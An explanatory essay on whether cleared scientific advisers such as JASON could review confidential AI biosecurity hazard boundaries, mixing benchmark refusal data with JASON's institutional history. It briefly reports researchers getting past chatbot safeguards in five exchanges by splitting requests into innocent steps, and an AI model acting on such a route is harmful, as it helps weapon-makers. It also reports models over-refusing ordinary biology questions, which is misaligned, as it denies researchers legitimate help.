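# JASON and other cleared scientific advisers as reviewers of confidential AI hazard boundaries

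## What a cleared reviewer of AI hazard boundaries would be asked to do

JASON is a group of about 65 to 70 scientists, most of them university professors, who have studied technical questions for the US government since 1960. Many of those questions are secret, so the members, called Jasons, hold security clearances. The group chooses its own members, and the agencies that pay for its studies have no say in the choice.

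AI developers and some governments now write confidential rules, called hazard boundaries, on which knowledge about biological and other weapons a model may not learn or give out. Outsiders usually see only the effects of these rules, when a model answers one question and declines the next. One proposal is to have independent scientists with security clearances check the boundaries, much as JASON has checked secret defence programmes. Whether that could work depends first on what the reviewers would be asked to do.

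Suppose a user asks a chatbot a series of questions about viruses. The first is what a virus consists of and how it copies itself. The next are how epidemiologists estimate the speed of an outbreak, how laboratories grow a virus and measure how much they have, and how they change its genes. The last is how someone would make a dangerous pathogen harder for the immune system to stop, or get hold of one without the authorities noticing. Nearly everyone would want the chatbot to answer the first question but not the last. But each question goes only a little further than the one before it, and somebody has to decide where the model stops answering.

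*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) records one such decision. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions and sorted them into three sets. They included a question only after three rounds of review and a consensus. The narrowest set covers routes to catastrophe, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Marshall and colleagues want developers to delete that material from training data and have models refuse it to almost everyone. The middle set covers general methods of virus engineering and is for verified scientists. The widest set covers ordinary biology, which a model should never refuse, and includes questions deliberately written to be close to the boundary.

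Open and closed questions can be closely related. Questions about how epidemiologists measure transmission are in the open set, while questions about judging whether an engineered organism could start a pandemic are in the closed set, though both use some of the same quantities. The team calls the threshold "currently a gradient, not a solid line" and concedes that experts will disagree about borderline cases.

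OpenAI draws its line differently, by level of detail more than by topic. Under its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), requests that could serve good or bad ends, such as those about virology experiments, get the general public a high-level explanation but not step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting. Both groups consulted biosecurity experts, so expert advice alone does not determine where the line goes.

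### Three places to apply the line

A developer can apply a boundary before training a model by using keyword lists or trained classifiers to find and remove documents from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on text without dual-use biology kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites that work and a study by Rathi and Radford as evidence that undoing a data filter takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added later. Filtering is imprecise, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that pathogen research that could be misused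 also supports vaccine work, and that a model may still infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones.

In unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further to overwrite or scramble particular knowledge. This costs less than retraining from scratch, but the Forum warns that a modest effort, such as a little extra training on a small dataset, can reverse it.

The remaining place to set a boundary is the conversation itself. Developers train models to refuse, and they run separate filters over requests and answers. The model still has the knowledge, and a patient user can get it by splitting a project into innocent-looking steps. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), a Hungarian article relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that researchers at Cisco needed only five exchanges to get past the restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude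 and Gemini. However, a developer can change a filter in a day and can open it for a verified laboratory, which nobody can do with knowledge the model never had.

A reviewer who asks to see "the boundary" might receive a list of deleted documents, a set of training examples, a classifier or a written policy. One company may have all of these, and they may be inconsistent with each other.

### Why the line is secret

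One reason to keep the list secret is that a precise account of what a model must not say also shows a weapon-maker what to look for. An account of where the model fails is even more dangerous. Marshall and colleagues found one high-risk theme on which most of the 52 models they tested answered every question. They published the finding but identified the theme only by a code. OpenAI also withholds details that could help people evade its safeguards.

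Another reason is commercial, since a good filter costs money to build and a rival could copy its training data and thresholds. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats information hazard and commercial confidentiality as separate constraints on openness. This seems right, because they call for different remedies. Choosing a reviewer with no ties to a competitor is enough to protect a trade secret, but not to make a dangerous recipe safe to share.

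The last reason is that a boundary may draw on classified information, and can contain some if officials helped write it. This matters most for nuclear weapons, where governments know which facts are sensitive but the law forbids them to explain why.

All three look the same from outside. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that companies are often opaque about the methods and results of their biological tests. Epoch AI says fear of spreading hazards may be part of the reason but doubts that it is "the full story".

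### Four questions for the reviewer

**Is the line technically right?** Experts and companies already disagree about this in public. Biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for the companies told the *New York Times* that several chatbots had given detailed help with turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). A reviewer would have to read the answers and know the laboratory work to judge between them, and this is the part of the job that a cleared virologist looks best suited to do.

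Even a virologist may be unable to judge a request from its text alone. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. One of them wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Such work can be legitimate, and Anthropic could not tell whether this was. It acted because of both the subject and the users' efforts to hide what they were doing. A reviewer would therefore have to ask whether the boundary covers conduct as well as topics.

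**Does it overblock or underblock?** Overblocking means refusing harmless requests, and underblocking means answering dangerous ones. In the BioTIER tests of 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on questions that should be refused, at 96.4 per cent, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered near the line between harmless and dangerous. Most of the models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. These figures measure refusal policy more than danger, because the graders recorded whether a model gave the requested information but did not check whether it was correct.

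Overblocking obstructs people doing ordinary work. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a post on a researcher's blog (bede.im, 2026), describes a question about how to remove human cells from patient samples so that a laboratory can sequence the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and four freely downloadable models answered, and the molecular biologist who marked the answers gave the best of them 85 per cent. The test involved only one question and one marker. The *Wall Street Journal*, again as cited by Origo, reported a more serious case in which Claude's restrictions allegedly hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

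Deciding how many errors of each kind to tolerate is partly a value judgement, and nobody has set a standard for it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, and asks developers to publish how often theirs block harmless prompts. A reviewer would need a sampling plan before concluding much from any such rate.

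**Is it applied as written?** A company can have a sound policy that its product doesn't follow. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, some weeks after the first run, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous questions had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. The bede.im author complains that in one week Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term of sequence analysis but talked freely about the genomics of pathogenic viruses. A reviewer who only read the policy, or tested the product only once, would miss all of this.

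**Is the secrecy justified?** Parts of a boundary can be public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) sets out a five-level scheme that sorts pathogen data by how much it would add to a model's dangerous abilities. BioTIER's categories are public, but its full question set is available only on request. These examples suggest that the categories can often be published even where the contents should not be, and a reviewer could ask which of the reasons for secrecy applies to each withheld part.

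The reviewer would also have to give the public some account of the findings. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a confidential panel receives every test prompt, the scoring rules, the reasons for the danger threshold and access to the exact version of the model. In its public summary, the panel concludes that the evidence supports the claim within a stated scope, with three minor gaps.

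Developers have little obligation to arrange this kind of review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion". Independent review is uncommon in research too. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found no independent verification of the central claim in any of them, though the sample was very small and had a single coder.

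### What a clearance opens

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The usual US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data. An agency, or a contractor with classified work, must nominate the person. Investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past, and officials decide. Officials can suspend or withdraw the clearance later. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that no one has a right to a clearance, and courts seldom question the reasons for a refusal. This is awkward for a scientist who reviews a government's own boundary, because the government under review can end the reviewer's access.

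To see a classified file, a reviewer needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that the reviewer requires it for an official task. A Jason with a Top Secret clearance who is studying viruses cannot read warhead designs. Whoever writes the terms of a review therefore decides much of what the reviewer will see, and a narrowly defined task can exclude the document that explains the rule.

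None of this gives access to a company's trade secrets, because a clearance covers only information the government has classified. A company owns its filter, so a reviewer needs either the company's consent, usually with a non-disclosure agreement, or a law that compels the company to disclose it. Engineers who operate a filter, in turn, may lack the clearance to learn why officials wanted a certain term in it. Where a boundary contains both kinds of secret, the reviewer needs permission from both the government and the company, and either can refuse.

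### Who could do the reviewing

Four kinds of outside adviser might do this job, and they differ mainly in who picks the reviewers and who receives the report.

JASON is a contract group that chooses its own members, so the agency sponsoring a study cannot fill the panel with people it favors. But the sponsor commissions and pays for the study and owns the report, so it can decline to ask a question or to publish the findings.

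A statutory advisory committee is a board whose members the government appoints. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such a board to have a charter and a balanced membership, and to announce its meetings and hold them in public. The agency may close sessions that deal with classified material or trade secrets, which would probably include most sessions on hazard boundaries.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution chartered by Congress, convene academy panels. The Academies choose the members, screen them for conflicts of interest, send the draft report to other experts for review and normally publish the result. They can also handle classified subjects, producing both a secret and a public version of the report. Congress exempted these panels from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 and wrote separate rules for them.

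A hired auditor works for a client, which may be a public body. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, chose SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER, to develop tests for biological threats, as SecureBio (2026) announced, after an earlier award from a US government centre. Where the client is the developer, the developer chooses the auditor, the scope and what information may be released. Ties to developers are hard to avoid altogether. Several AI firms helped to pay for BioTIER, although BioTIER states that funders had no part in the content. OpenAI notes that most experts in breaking safeguards lack biological knowledge, while most biologists have little practice in breaking models. People who can do both are scarce, and the companies already employ or consult many of them.

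A second law, the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, makes it matter who holds the report. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Act, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, including those for classified information and confidential business information. A JASON study of a government boundary would be an agency record, and a persistent requester might obtain at least its unclassified pages. A requester could not use the Act to obtain an auditor's report that stays with the developer, even if its contents were harmless, because the Act does not cover a private company's own files.

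## How JASON works and what it did in the Vietnam War

JASON grew out of the alarm in Washington after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Physicists had helped the government win the Second World War, and officials wanted a younger generation to do the same kind of work. In January 1960 about 20 physicists, most of them theorists with free summers, formed a group to advise on nuclear matters. The Pentagon called it Project Sunrise. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of the first chairman, disliked the name and suggested Jason, after the hero of the Greek myth. The name is not an acronym, despite the capitals.

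JASON's members have always chosen new members themselves. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that they stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to go. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become its head, had belonged for 14 years and was still newer than most. Long membership is useful to the agencies because officials change jobs, while the Jasons remember what a programme promised ten years ago. It also makes the group slow to change. No woman joined until 1983, and in 2011 nine in ten Jasons were men.

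Jasons earned $850 a day in 2004, though Finkbeiner writes that they could have made ten times more by consulting for industry. According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports. That is roughly half a million dollars per report.

JASON does not publish a list of its members, and in 2019 only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged their membership. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 members, while a government notice of May 2026, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives about 70, which may include senior advisers who no longer come every summer. The missing list would matter more in a review of an AI company than in a review of a missile, because a professor of biology or computer science may well consult for an AI developer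 or own shares in one, and outsiders cannot check without knowing the professor's name.

### One study from start to finish

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is a convenient study to follow because the Pentagon released it together with the sponsor's instructions.

A study starts with a question from an agency. In this case, the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering wanted to know how close researchers were to machines with general intelligence. JASON accepts only specific, answerable questions, and its leaders help the agency write them. The office settled on four questions and wanted a yes or no answer to each, including whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need and whether people could trust such machines to behave correctly.

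Agencies present their proposals at a spring meeting, where the Jasons question the officials and choose which studies to take on. In 2011 JASON had more requests than it could accept.

The agency then has to pay. JASON is not a company, so another organisation holds its contract: first the Institute for Defense Analyses, then SRI, and later MITRE. Agencies buy studies by placing orders on MITRE's umbrella contract. An official quoted in Aftergood (2019), *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, calls these orders "essentially mini-contracts". Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon committed no money when it awarded the present contract, with a ceiling of about $47 million, in 2021. The contract record on HigherGov shows that MITRE was the only bidder and that several agencies may use the contract.

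The arrangement lets an agency with no previous connection to JASON order a study without negotiating a contract from scratch. A health agency could therefore ask for a review of a biological hazard boundary. An AI company would need an agency willing to sponsor the review, because the contract serves only the government.

The arrangement is also vulnerable because it depends on a single contract, which one Pentagon office can decline to renew, as it did in 2019. The present contract allowed new orders until 27 August 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to take over the management. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, saying the work had to be unbiased. A March 2026 order listed on HigherGov, worth up to $7.0 million, funds the group's operations until the end of February 2027. It is not publicly clear whether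 a new umbrella contract has followed.

The Jasons do their main work over about six weeks in summer, in a secure building in La Jolla, San Diego, where MITRE provides classified offices and computers. For the AI study, the Assistant Secretary opened the briefings on 27 June 2016. Most of the other speakers came from universities, and the discussions with them took several full days. The Jasons then worked through the problem themselves. They try to argue from scientific first principles and do their own calculations, and they occasionally do experiments.

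Jasons who did not work on a study read the draft and criticise it. This replaces journal peer review, which is impossible for a secret paper. JASON usually issues the report under its own name. The AI report lists a contact at MITRE but no individual authors.

JASON delivers its reports by 1 October, the start of the government's financial year, although the public version of its AI study is dated January 2017. Once a report is delivered, the sponsor owns it and can publish it, ignore it or withhold it. The Pentagon published the AI study, but the Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study of ways to evaluate crop production, even though nothing in it was classified. Aftergood reports that the department's lawyers argued that the law protects advice an agency receives while it is making a decision. If that is correct, a review of an AI filter could probably be withheld for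 the same reason.

Finkbeiner estimates that half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified. JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its studies, so even its members have only a rough idea of how much good their work does.

### Could Jasons judge a biological boundary?

JASON began as a group of physicists. In the 1970s its sponsors began to ask about subjects outside physics, and after some acrimony the group admitted other scientists. By the end of the 1980s it had computer scientists, mathematicians and oceanographers. Biologists followed in the 1990s, and JASON had to hold sessions to help them and the physicists understand each other, in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half of the members were physicists. Statistical questions had also become more common. One sponsor asked how well anyone could predict rare events such as terrorist attacks from so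 little data. The same lack of data affects any estimate of how much an AI model raises the risk of a biological attack.

Finkbeiner names several biological studies. In one, Jasons looked for ways to counter weapon-makers who might use genetic engineering to make deadly microbes. In others, they examined whether naval sonar was making whales beach themselves, what the military could gain from the genetic data of all its personnel, and how drugs affect thinking. An initially secret report for the State Department attributed the strange sounds US diplomats had heard in Havana to crickets rather than microwave weapons.

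The genetic engineering study is the closest to checking a hazard boundary. Countering an engineered microbe requires deciding which changes would make it dangerous, and setting a boundary depends on much the same judgement. So JASON has had members who could discuss the question, but outsiders can't tell how well they answered it or how many working virologists belong today. The record of the current contract lists example studies on subjects including space systems, sensors, pulsed power and ageing plutonium. None of the examples is biological, but they are only a sample, so they are weak evidence about JASON's current expertise in biology.

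JASON's rules would also restrict the review. It does not advise on policy, and Joyce planned to remind sponsors that its members did not think they could usefully do social science. The members could measure how often a model overblocks and underblocks, but someone else would have to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept. They might also have little to offer on how malicious users disguise their purpose, which is partly a question about human behavior.

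Timing is another difficulty. In the BioTIER tests, one model's refusal rate on dangerous questions changed by 28 percentage points within weeks. A panel that meets mainly in summer could examine how a company chose its boundary, but a study delivered in October might describe a filter the company had already replaced. An agency would need someone else to repeat the tests during the year.

JASON's record on AI is mixed. The Pentagon asked it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, including whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. The Jasons answered, "Generally speaking, no". They recognised that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had transformed image and speech recognition. But they thought AI was still advancing one domain at a time, and found "no present signs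 of any corresponding revolution in AGI". They suggested that deep learning might affect AGI only modestly and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI spending modest too. They added that most computer scientists considered talk of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, was stronger than what the Jasons wrote. The Jasons described the research of 2016 and the opinion of computer scientists, although they plainly shared that opinion.

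The answer was a defensible description of AI in 2016 but a poor guide to what came next. Today's chatbots can both discuss virology and write software, and they are built on deep learning, which the Jasons expected to matter little for general intelligence. People still argue about whether such systems count as AGI, but it would be hard to argue now that progress comes only one domain at a time.

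Other parts of the report have aged well. The Jasons warned that deep neural networks were weak on reliability, verification and resistance to attack, because such a network approximates a function with perhaps millions of dimensions and engineers have very little intuition about where it will fail. The researchers who recently talked three leading chatbots past their restrictions in five exchanges exploited a weakness of this kind. The Jasons also noticed that increasingly only large organisations with big datasets and many processors could do the most advanced AI research. This is awkward for JASON, because most of its members are professors and much of the relevant experience is now inside the companies they would review.

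JASON may have misjudged the direction of the field partly because it heard mostly from academics, and it cited a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern. Although JASON is independent of its sponsors, it is still influenced by what most scientists in a field believe at the time. Biosecurity specialists and AI companies disagree about where a hazard boundary should go, so the choice of speakers could largely determine the result of a review.

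Internal criticism does not catch everything either. The summary of the AI report describes self-driving cars as limited "less by technology than by policy". In a later chapter, the Jasons wrote that the cars' performance was only now becoming acceptable in benign environments, and listed unsolved technical problems.

### The sensor barrier

JASON's best-known work dates from 1966, when the United States was bombing North Vietnam to stop it from sending soldiers and supplies to the south. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had begun to doubt that the bombing worked. Two senior science advisers, Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky, persuaded him to support a summer study of alternatives. Forty-seven scientists met for ten days in June at a school in Wellesley, Massachusetts, with guards outside day and night. They finished their report in August.

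The scientists concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the south. North Vietnam was mainly a farming country with little industry to destroy, and the forces in the south needed few supplies. If bombs could not stop the supplies at their source, the United States would have to find and stop them on the way.

The scientists proposed two barriers. Near the coast, along the zone that divided North from South Vietnam, troops would block the route by conventional means. Further west and into Laos, where the terrain was too rough for soldiers to hold, aircraft would drop small mines and electronic sensors. The sensors would detect movement and signal aircraft overhead, and bombers would attack whatever the sensors had found. An earlier barrier plan had needed many more troops, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the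 armed services, had estimated that it would take up to four years to build. The scientists thought theirs could be in place within about a year.

McNamara hoped the barrier would let him reduce the bombing and bring North Vietnam to negotiate. The US commander in the Pacific called the idea impractical. On 15 September 1966 McNamara ordered the work to begin anyway, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs' final judgement. The barrier was estimated to cost $1.5 billion to build and $740 million a year to run.

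Construction of the ground barrier stopped in October 1968 and was never finished. Sensors along the truck routes from Laos worked well, but the military never deployed the ones meant for footpaths, and many of the special munitions failed. McNamara later insisted that the system had reduced infiltration to some degree. In 1969, Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the barrier had missed its goals at high cost. The system had been planned as a replacement for bombing, but the part that survived was an airborne system that found targets for bombers in Laos.

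Accounts differ on how much of this was JASON's work. Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member, maintained that a separate group called JASON East had done it. But the report appeared as a study by the JASON Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the public has attributed it to JASON ever since.

The scientists first assessed the bombing, and that assessment was useful whether or not anybody built a barrier. They then offered McNamara a barrier system of their own design. Officers who doubted it now had to argue with its inventors, whom McNamara trusted more than his generals. The inventors had an interest in the barrier's success, so they could not give him a disinterested opinion of it. The Pentagon's official history blames McNamara more than the scientists, for adopting an idea from academics, forcing it on a reluctant military and rejecting informed criticism.

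A review of a hazard boundary could go wrong in the same way. A virologist who helps a developer decide which documents to remove from its training data has a stake in that choice and should not certify it. So few people understand both virology and AI models that a sponsor would have to keep some of them out of the design work to have anyone left to review the result.

### The secret study against nuclear weapons

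Jasons also wrote a study that they hoped would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official remark in the spring of 1966 that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson attributed the suggestion to Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who had been ambassador to South Vietnam, and said he did not know whether Taylor was serious. Dyson and three other physical scientists, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, decided to work out what would happen if the United States tried it.

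So the idea came from JASON's members rather than a sponsor. That would be harder now because an agency has to request every study, so a member worried about a hazard boundary would first have to find an official who wanted it studied.

The four men spent a combined three months working on the study and called almost all of their conclusions tentative. Weinberg later inferred from the March 1967 date on the cover that they had done the work in the summer of 1966.

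In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only tactical use, meaning strikes on military targets in the area of fighting that avoided civilian casualties as far as practicable. They left out attacks on cities, explaining that they wanted to keep to technical military analysis and avoid "political and moral judgments". Presumably they also knew that officers could dismiss professors' moral objections more easily than their calculations.

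They first asked what nuclear weapons could hit. In war games an average strike killed or wounded about 100 enemy soldiers, but the games assumed large forces fighting in the open. In Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under the trees. During one exercise a reconnaissance aircraft flew eight sorties over planted targets, such as an infantry company and a column of trucks, and found none of them. A slower aircraft found 31 per cent of its targets. The United States already had plenty of firepower but lacked a way to find the enemy, and nuclear weapons would not help with that.

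Bridges and airfields were better targets. The authors also considered using nuclear blasts to knock down forest across the supply trails. This would work at first, but they pointed out that "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two, and the fallen trunks would then protect the men from the next blast. Replacing the whole bombing campaign against the supply routes would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

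The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, and another contractor had run war games in which nuclear weapons were more effective. Dyson and colleagues attributed this mainly to the games being too short. Players committed large forces to intense battles within a few days, and those forces made excellent targets. The games could not represent a long, indecisive campaign. If they had gone on longer, Dyson and colleagues argued, the enemy would have withdrawn into the forest and the war would have returned to stalemate.

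They then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. American forces were concentrated in 14 large bases, each packed with troops, aircraft and stores. A coordinated attack with about 100 weapons would have "essentially annihilated" the ability of the United States to fight in Vietnam, and a few scattered attacks would still have caused very heavy casualties. The army could not disperse its bases enough to prevent this. It could build shelters for about a tenth of what the bases had cost, but building them would have revealed that the Americans expected a nuclear attack.

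Dyson later summarized the main conclusion for Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper: the United States offers its adversaries much better nuclear targets than they offer it. The report reached this conclusion without claiming that using the weapons would be wrong, so a reader who cared only about American military advantage would have had reason to agree.

The last part of the study covered long-term effects. American use of tactical nuclear weapons would set an example, and rebels elsewhere would try to get them. It would also break a widely recognised rule against using any nuclear weapon, which might encourage more countries to acquire them. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* reproduces the study's statement that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

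Weinberg admitted decades later that the study's conclusions were pretty much what the four had expected from the beginning. He would not have helped write it otherwise, for ethical reasons that they left out of the study. This counts against the view that JASON was neutral, but it does not make the arguments wrong, and anyone can check them now that most of the text is public. In 1967 only a few people with clearances could do so, and they didn't know what the four had hoped to find. A cleared reviewer of an AI boundary may also arrive with firm views, so it would help if the reviewer stated them.

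The study's effect is uncertain. According to POGO, Seymour Deitchman, who worked for many years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, said in 2003 that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the study. Gordon MacDonald, a Jason and a senior executive of the same institute, recalled that it had made a strong impression on McNamara and President Johnson. Both men spoke decades later, and both had worked for the organisation that issued the study. It is also unclear how serious the talk had been, so the study may have prevented a disaster or argued against something that nobody was going to do.

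### The protests and the members who left

In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war that included an account of the barrier. This first brought the group to public attention, according to *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006). Antiwar activists began to look for Jasons at their universities. In 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia, where several Jasons taught. In Paris an audience stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate and an early Jason, from giving a lecture because he would not discuss the group. Somebody burned down MacDonald's garage, and protesters called Richard Garwin, another prominent member, a "baby killer".

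The Jasons had been divided over the war since about 1966. Some who opposed it left, while others stayed and moved into unclassified civilian work. JASON later produced early studies of acid rain and global warming. In the same period, the group moved from the Institute for Defense Analyses to SRI.

The nuclear study could have helped the Jasons defend themselves, but its contents were secret. Dyson recalled in the Web of Stories interview that lists of JASON titles circulated openly, and colleagues in France and Italy discovered that he had written something about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They naturally suspected the worst, and he could not show them that he had argued against using the weapons.

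The Pentagon released the study in December 2002, with some passages removed, and it became public on 9 March 2003, according to Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. The Pentagon's letter responds to a 1998 request, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the Nautilus Institute, the research group that obtained the study, waited 19 years for it.

For about thirty years, the public could blame Jasons for the barrier but could not credit them for the nuclear study, which was secret. That secrecy would also have protected them if the study had been careless or had recommended an attack. Outsiders could not tell good advice from bad, and its authors could not correct a false impression without breaking the law.

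Reviewers of a hazard boundary would face a worse form of this problem. If nobody uses an AI model to build a biological weapon, it will be hard to show that the boundary was the reason. If a model refuses to help with legitimate medical research, people will complain immediately, and they may blame a panel that had advised against the restriction. Scientists who remember the 1970s might reasonably ask for a public summary before they agree to serve. Dyson's colleagues saw only the title of his report, but a summary could also give the question and the general conclusion without describing the dangerous material.

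### Unwelcome advice

JASON is known for bluntness largely because some of its reviews disappointed a project's supporters. In the late 1980s, for example, it reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a Pentagon plan to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit to destroy Soviet missiles. The plan's promoters did not welcome JASON's doubts.

The hafnium bomb is a clearer case. Its backers promised the power of a small atomic bomb in a weapon the size of a hand grenade. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official, paid JASON $20,000 to examine the idea, and the Jasons found "fatal flaws" in it. Congress soon ended the programme, and by Zimmerman's account this saved at least tens of millions of dollars.

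But Zimmerman had asked for that review, and he was happy with the result. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like "throwing raw meat to a lion". Officials who already suspect a project will fail have a good reason to send it to JASON, so the list of weapons JASON has rejected is weaker evidence of its independence than it seems. A better test is whether an agency would ask JASON to examine something the agency had designed and wanted to keep, such as a hazard boundary.

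JASON's 1995 study of small nuclear tests came closer to that. Governments were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and some American officials and weapon designers wanted it to permit very small explosions, which they thought necessary to keep old warheads reliable. The Jasons concluded that the United States could have confidence in its weapons without testing them. President Clinton then supported a complete ban and signed the treaty in 1996. The study's summary was unclassified, so people without clearances could read and dispute its reasoning while the decision was still open.

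## The breaks with DARPA in 2002 and the Pentagon in 2019

JASON has twice lost the sponsor whose contract paid for its offices and staff. It broke with DARPA in 2002, when the agency wanted to choose some of its members. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew the umbrella contract, saying it wanted to save money. Both times another government office took JASON on, though no law required any office to do so.

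### DARPA's three candidates

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops risky new technology for the Pentagon, had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years. Late in 2001 it insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), the Jasons judged that the candidates did not meet the group's standards and refused to admit them. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million agreement.

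*Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) lists some of those standards. A Jason must have significant research achievements, hold a tenured post at a research university and be willing to give up much of the summer. A company executive fails the second condition, however good the research. The Jasons declined to name the three people, so outsiders could not judge whether the group had rejected weak candidates or merely unfamiliar ones.

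Jan Walker, a DARPA spokeswoman, would not discuss the candidates and gave another reason for the break. She told Puzzanghera that the Jasons had been very valuable in the Cold War, when the Pentagon needed physicists for problems such as detecting submarines. She said technology had since moved towards computing, and the Jasons had chosen to remain a physics group. Steven Block, a Jason at Stanford University, replied that nearly 40 per cent of the members had doctorates in other fields and that JASON had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. This shows that JASON had broadened, but the number of biology reports doesn't address Walker's complaint about information technology.

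Still, DARPA insisted on three particular individuals when it could have asked JASON to recruit more computer scientists and let the group choose them. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, told Physics Today that the group could only accept or reject the demand. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Puzzanghera pointed out that JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defence and nuclear testing, and congressional staff said many people on Capitol Hill saw a political motive.

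Not everyone in the administration opposed JASON. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, publicly praised the Jasons while they were looking for a new sponsor. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment. There is fairly good evidence that DARPA wanted influence over the group, because choosing members is a form of influence whatever the purpose. There is only circumstantial evidence that it wanted to punish the group for particular findings.

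Rush Holt, a physicist and member of Congress, defended JASON in a letter of 26 March to the leaders of two House defence committees. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reproduces the letter, in which he argued that letting the Pentagon choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice". He also warned that the government had to decide by 1 April if JASON was to hold its spring meeting. JASON's yearly calendar gives a sponsor leverage, because a delay of a few weeks can prevent a whole summer of work.

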